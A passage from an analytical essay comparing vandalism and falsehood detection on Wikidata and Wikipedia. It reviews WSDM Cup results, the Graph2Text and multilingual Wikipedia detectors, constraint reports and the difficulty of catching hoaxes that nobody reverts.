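A single context feature, the number of edits the user had made in the training data, had a ROC AUC of 0.952 by itself, higher than that of the untuned model with all 47 features. So information about the edit's author was more useful for detection than the edit itself.

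Three of the content features measured how common the edited relation and its value were in Wikidata. As a group they had a ROC AUC of 0.807 but a PR AUC of only 0.005, close to random flagging. Heindorf and colleagues also tried features that resemble schema rules, such as how probable a value is for its relation. A person's gender, for instance, should be "male" or "female", with a few exceptions. None of these features improved the detector, which the researchers attribute to how loosely connected Wikidata still was. Features based on references barely helped either, because few editors were using references yet.

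This study used real vandalism to directly test two supposed advantages of structured data, typed values and source records, and neither helped. But the study dates from 2016, and a feature that can find bad edits may not improve a model that already finds them in another way.

In 2017 Heindorf and colleagues ran the WSDM Cup, a competition in which programs had to score Wikidata edits for vandalism in near real time. The winning system, described in *A Production Oriented Approach for Vandalism Detection in Wikidata* (Crescenzi, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017), had a ROC AUC of 0.947 and a PR AUC of 0.458. It left out the three features about relations and values.

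They had also noticed that nobody rolled back edits from a session in which a user created a new entry. They weren't sure why, but gave these edits the lowest possible score. This made sense in the competition because the test labels presumably followed the same pattern, but on the live site the system would have treated every false claim in a new entry as harmless.

### Text and statements in the same store

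Wikidata contains both free text and a knowledge graph. Each entry begins with labels, descriptions and aliases in ordinary language, followed by the statements and links to Wikipedia. The same people edit the text and the statements, and one program can score both.

The Cup's winner had a ROC AUC of 0.997 on heads (text) and 0.921 on bodies (statements), and every other system also did better on heads. Heindorf and colleagues explain that vandalism in the text mostly involves wording, such as swear words or odd capital letters, while vandalism in the statements often involves wrong facts. This looks like good evidence that falsehoods are harder to find in a graph.

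However, one highly reputable user caused much of the gap. On 19 June 2016 this user made 1,287 slightly incorrect edits with an automatic tool, and the edits were later rolled back. They made up nearly 12% of the labelled vandalism in the test. Without them, the winner's overall ROC AUC was 0.988 instead of 0.947. The winner could not have scored 0.997 on heads if many of these badly ranked edits had been there, so nearly all of them must have been in bodies.

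In the 2016 test, which didn't include this incident, the best model had a ROC AUC of 0.985 on heads and 0.981 on bodies. Its PR AUC was lower on bodies (0.216) than on heads (0.575), partly because vandalism is rarer there, at 0.2% of edits to bodies compared with 1.3% of edits to heads.

The best model also improved more on statements when it scored all of a user's edits to an entry in one session together, instead of one at a time. Its ROC AUC rose from 0.879 to 0.981 on bodies but only from 0.980 to 0.985 on heads. A bad statement is apparently hard to recognise alone but much easier alongside the same person's other edits. If someone planted a falsehood in a single edit, there would be no other edits to compare it with.

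The 1,287 edits are the closest thing in this data to plausible falsehoods from a trusted account, although they were probably mistakes. ROC AUC is an average over the bad edits, so the published scores show how the systems ranked these edits alone. If x is the winner's ROC AUC for them,

0.883 × 0.988 + 0.117 × x = 0.947,

which gives x ≈ 0.64. The same calculation for Heindorf and colleagues' own detector gives about 0.57. Both are close to chance, from systems that ranked the rest of the vandalism almost perfectly.

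### Which relation was edited

Google ran Freebase and later shut it down in favour of Wikidata. Heindorf and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which Tan and colleagues trained a model to predict which new Freebase triples were of low quality. The relation a triple used was, on its own, a better predictor than all the features of the editor's record combined.

The named relation is an advantage of Wikidata's structure, because an edit to a Wikipedia paragraph doesn't include one. But the relation shows only where errors tend to occur. (Aeroflot, headquarters location, Moscow) and (Aeroflot, headquarters location, Stockholm) use the same relation, so a score based on the relation alone would be the same for both.

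In Wikidata, by contrast, context was more useful than content. The labels may explain the difference. Tan and colleagues labeled a new triple low quality if somebody deleted it within four weeks, which would include many honest mistakes. Such mistakes probably cluster in relations that are hard to fill in correctly, while vandalism depends more on who is editing. Heindorf and colleagues' main feature for relations also measured how common a relation was rather than identifying it.

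### Constraint reports

Wikidata publishes constraint violation reports, which list statements that break the rules for their relation. Sarabadani and colleagues give the example of a cat recorded as the spouse of a human. Like any type check, such a report would miss a headquarters falsely recorded as being in Stockholm, because a city is a valid value for that relation.

Sarabadani and colleagues describe the reports but don't measure how many false statements they catch, and neither their detector nor Heindorf and colleagues' has a feature that counts violations. The nearest evidence is that the features resembling schema rules didn't improve the 2016 detector.

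Researchers could measure this with published data. The WSDM Cup corpus includes about 92,000 rolled-back edits to the bodies of entries, and a program could check how many of them added a statement that broke a constraint. Suppose 20% did, compared with 2% of the edits that patrollers left alone. Because about 0.15% of edits to bodies were rolled back, vandalism would account for only about 1.5% of the violations. The violation reports would then be a poor place to look for planted claims, though they could still be very useful for cleaning up the graph.

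Another tool, Kian, compares Wikidata's statements with values it extracts from Wikipedia. This could catch the Stockholm claim if the article on Aeroflot still lists Moscow. The check works only if the two sites are independent, but some Wikipedia infoboxes take their values from Wikidata. A false value copied into an infobox this way could match the Wikidata statement and seem correct.

### Turning statements back into sentences

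In 2017, after somebody vandalised Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem were told it was "Despacito", a popular song at the time. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Linguistic Fusion*, use this incident to show how far one bad statement can spread. The song would pass a type rule for anthems, but most people who know what an anthem is would notice the error at once.

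The Graph2Text detector is designed to use that kind of knowledge. It compares an entry before and after an edit and lists each change. It turns each changed triple into a short text by replacing the identifiers with their English names and adding a prefix that marks the change as an insertion, a removal or an alteration. A language model that can read about 100 languages scores each text, and a second model combines the average score with facts about the edit and the editor. Labels and descriptions go through the same process, so one language model handles them as well as the triples.

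On edits from the summer of 2023, Graph2Text had a ROC AUC of 0.924. Patrollers using it would need to review 29% of edits to find 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% using ORES. People had reverted 6.2% of the edits in this test set, because the researchers had kept only about five unreverted edits for every reverted one. If only 0.2% of edits were vandalism, as in the Cup's corpus, fewer than one in 100 reviewed edits would be vandalism.

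The workload figures are also uncertain. Patrollers could reportedly find 90% of the vandalism by reviewing 9% of edits, and 70% by reviewing 4%. With 6.2% of edits reverted, these figures would imply a ROC AUC of at least 0.95, so the published results are inconsistent with each other. The ranking of the two systems is more certain, because Graph2Text also beat ORES on 755 edits that an experienced editor had labelled.

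That editor, though experienced, marked about a quarter of the original 1,000 edits "Not Sure", and the researchers left those out of the test. The 1,000 edits weren't a random sample of everything on Wikidata, but a well-made false statement seems more likely to be marked "Not Sure" than to be among the obvious vandalism.

Trokhymovych and colleagues also tested one version that used only the content of the edit and another that used only metadata, such as the age of the editor's account, and the two did about equally well. In 2016, content features were much weaker than context features, and Sarabadani and colleagues reached a PR AUC of 0.014 without information about the user, compared with 0.403 with it. Content-based detection improved by using a language model to process the triple as text, whereas structural features had added little.

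The structure still helped by identifying exactly what had changed, and the language model then assessed whether the result made sense. It would probably flag "Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito", but "Aeroflot, headquarters location, Stockholm" reads like thousands of true statements, and the model scores each change separately, apparently without seeing the rest of the entry. Searching for other values under the same relation would expose the Aeroflot claim, but the system doesn't do this.

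### The same method on Wikipedia

Two years earlier, several of the same researchers had built a detector for Wikipedia, described in Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues (2023), *Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia*. It covers 47 languages and has nearly the same design, with the same base language model, the same type of second model and reverted edits as labels, so the two systems offer the closest available comparison between Wikidata and Wikipedia.

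| | Wikidata (Graph2Text) | Wikipedia (2023 detector) |
|---|---|---|
| Edits in the test | 645,264 | 1,079,265 |
| Period | three months in 2023 | one week in July 2022 |
| Share reverted | 6.2% | 7% |
| ROC AUC | 0.924 | 0.88 |

By this measure, bad edits were somewhat easier to recognise on the structured site.

Several differences between the tests could explain a gap of this size. The Wikidata researchers removed edits that users made and then reverted themselves, along with edit wars, in which editors repeatedly undo each other's changes. Together these were 57.7% of the reverted edits and probably among the hardest to classify. The Wikipedia researchers describe removing only edit wars. They also capped the number of edits per language, so small Wikipedias were overrepresented.

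Extracting the changes is also harder from Wikipedia's prose than from Wikidata, where the software records which statement a user changed. For Wikipedia, the program had to find the changed paragraphs, split them into sentences and match the old sentences with the new ones. Even then, about 44% of edits had no text changes for the language model to process, because they affected only things like images, references or tables.

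The Wikipedia detector had a ROC AUC of 0.84 without any information about the user, the same as ORES with that information. Adding user information raised the detector's ROC AUC to 0.88. Treating every anonymous edit as vandalism gave 0.75. As on Wikidata, a large part of the signal comes from who made the edit, and most of the rest comes from how it reads.

Older results also favour Wikidata slightly. Sarabadani and colleagues cite a 2011 Wikipedia detector with a ROC AUC of 0.963, compared with 0.991 for the 2016 Wikidata detector. Heindorf and colleagues still wrote in 2017 that Wikidata's detectors had to catch up with Wikipedia's. Vandalism made up about 7% of edits in a hand-labelled Wikipedia sample but only about 0.2% of Wikidata edits, so a Wikidata detector with the same ROC AUC produces many more false alarms for each case it finds.

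### Hoaxes and other falsehoods that nobody reverts

Hoaxes are false articles or passages written to look genuine, and they are the closest thing on Wikipedia to carefully planted claims. We can learn very little about them from the detectors above. The 2023 system excludes edits that create new pages, so it never scores an invented article when it first appears. If later editors tidy up the article and nobody reverts them, their edits count as good in the training data.

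The same problem affects any false claim that survives until the researchers collect their data. The test then counts the claim as a good edit and penalises a detector that flags it. Longer-lasting falsehoods are more likely to be miscounted this way, so these scores are least informative about the falsehoods that were hardest to find.

Checking claims against outside sources would avoid some of this. Heindorf and colleagues' 2017 overview mentions two Wikipedia detectors that used search engines to check whether edits were correct. Both did better than earlier systems, but only on a small dataset, and the method would be hard to apply to hundreds of millions of edits. It would also work less well if other websites had copied the hoax.

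Wikidata's structure might make invented people and things easier to detect. Many entries have identifiers that link them to outside databases, such as library catalogues or the film database IMDb. A single query could list every supposed author without a library identifier, which would take far longer to compile from the text of Wikipedia articles. The list would also include many real but obscure authors, and a hoaxer could keep an invented author off it by copying somebody else's identifier. But the copied identifier would appear on two entries, and a program can find that duplicate without knowing anything about either author.
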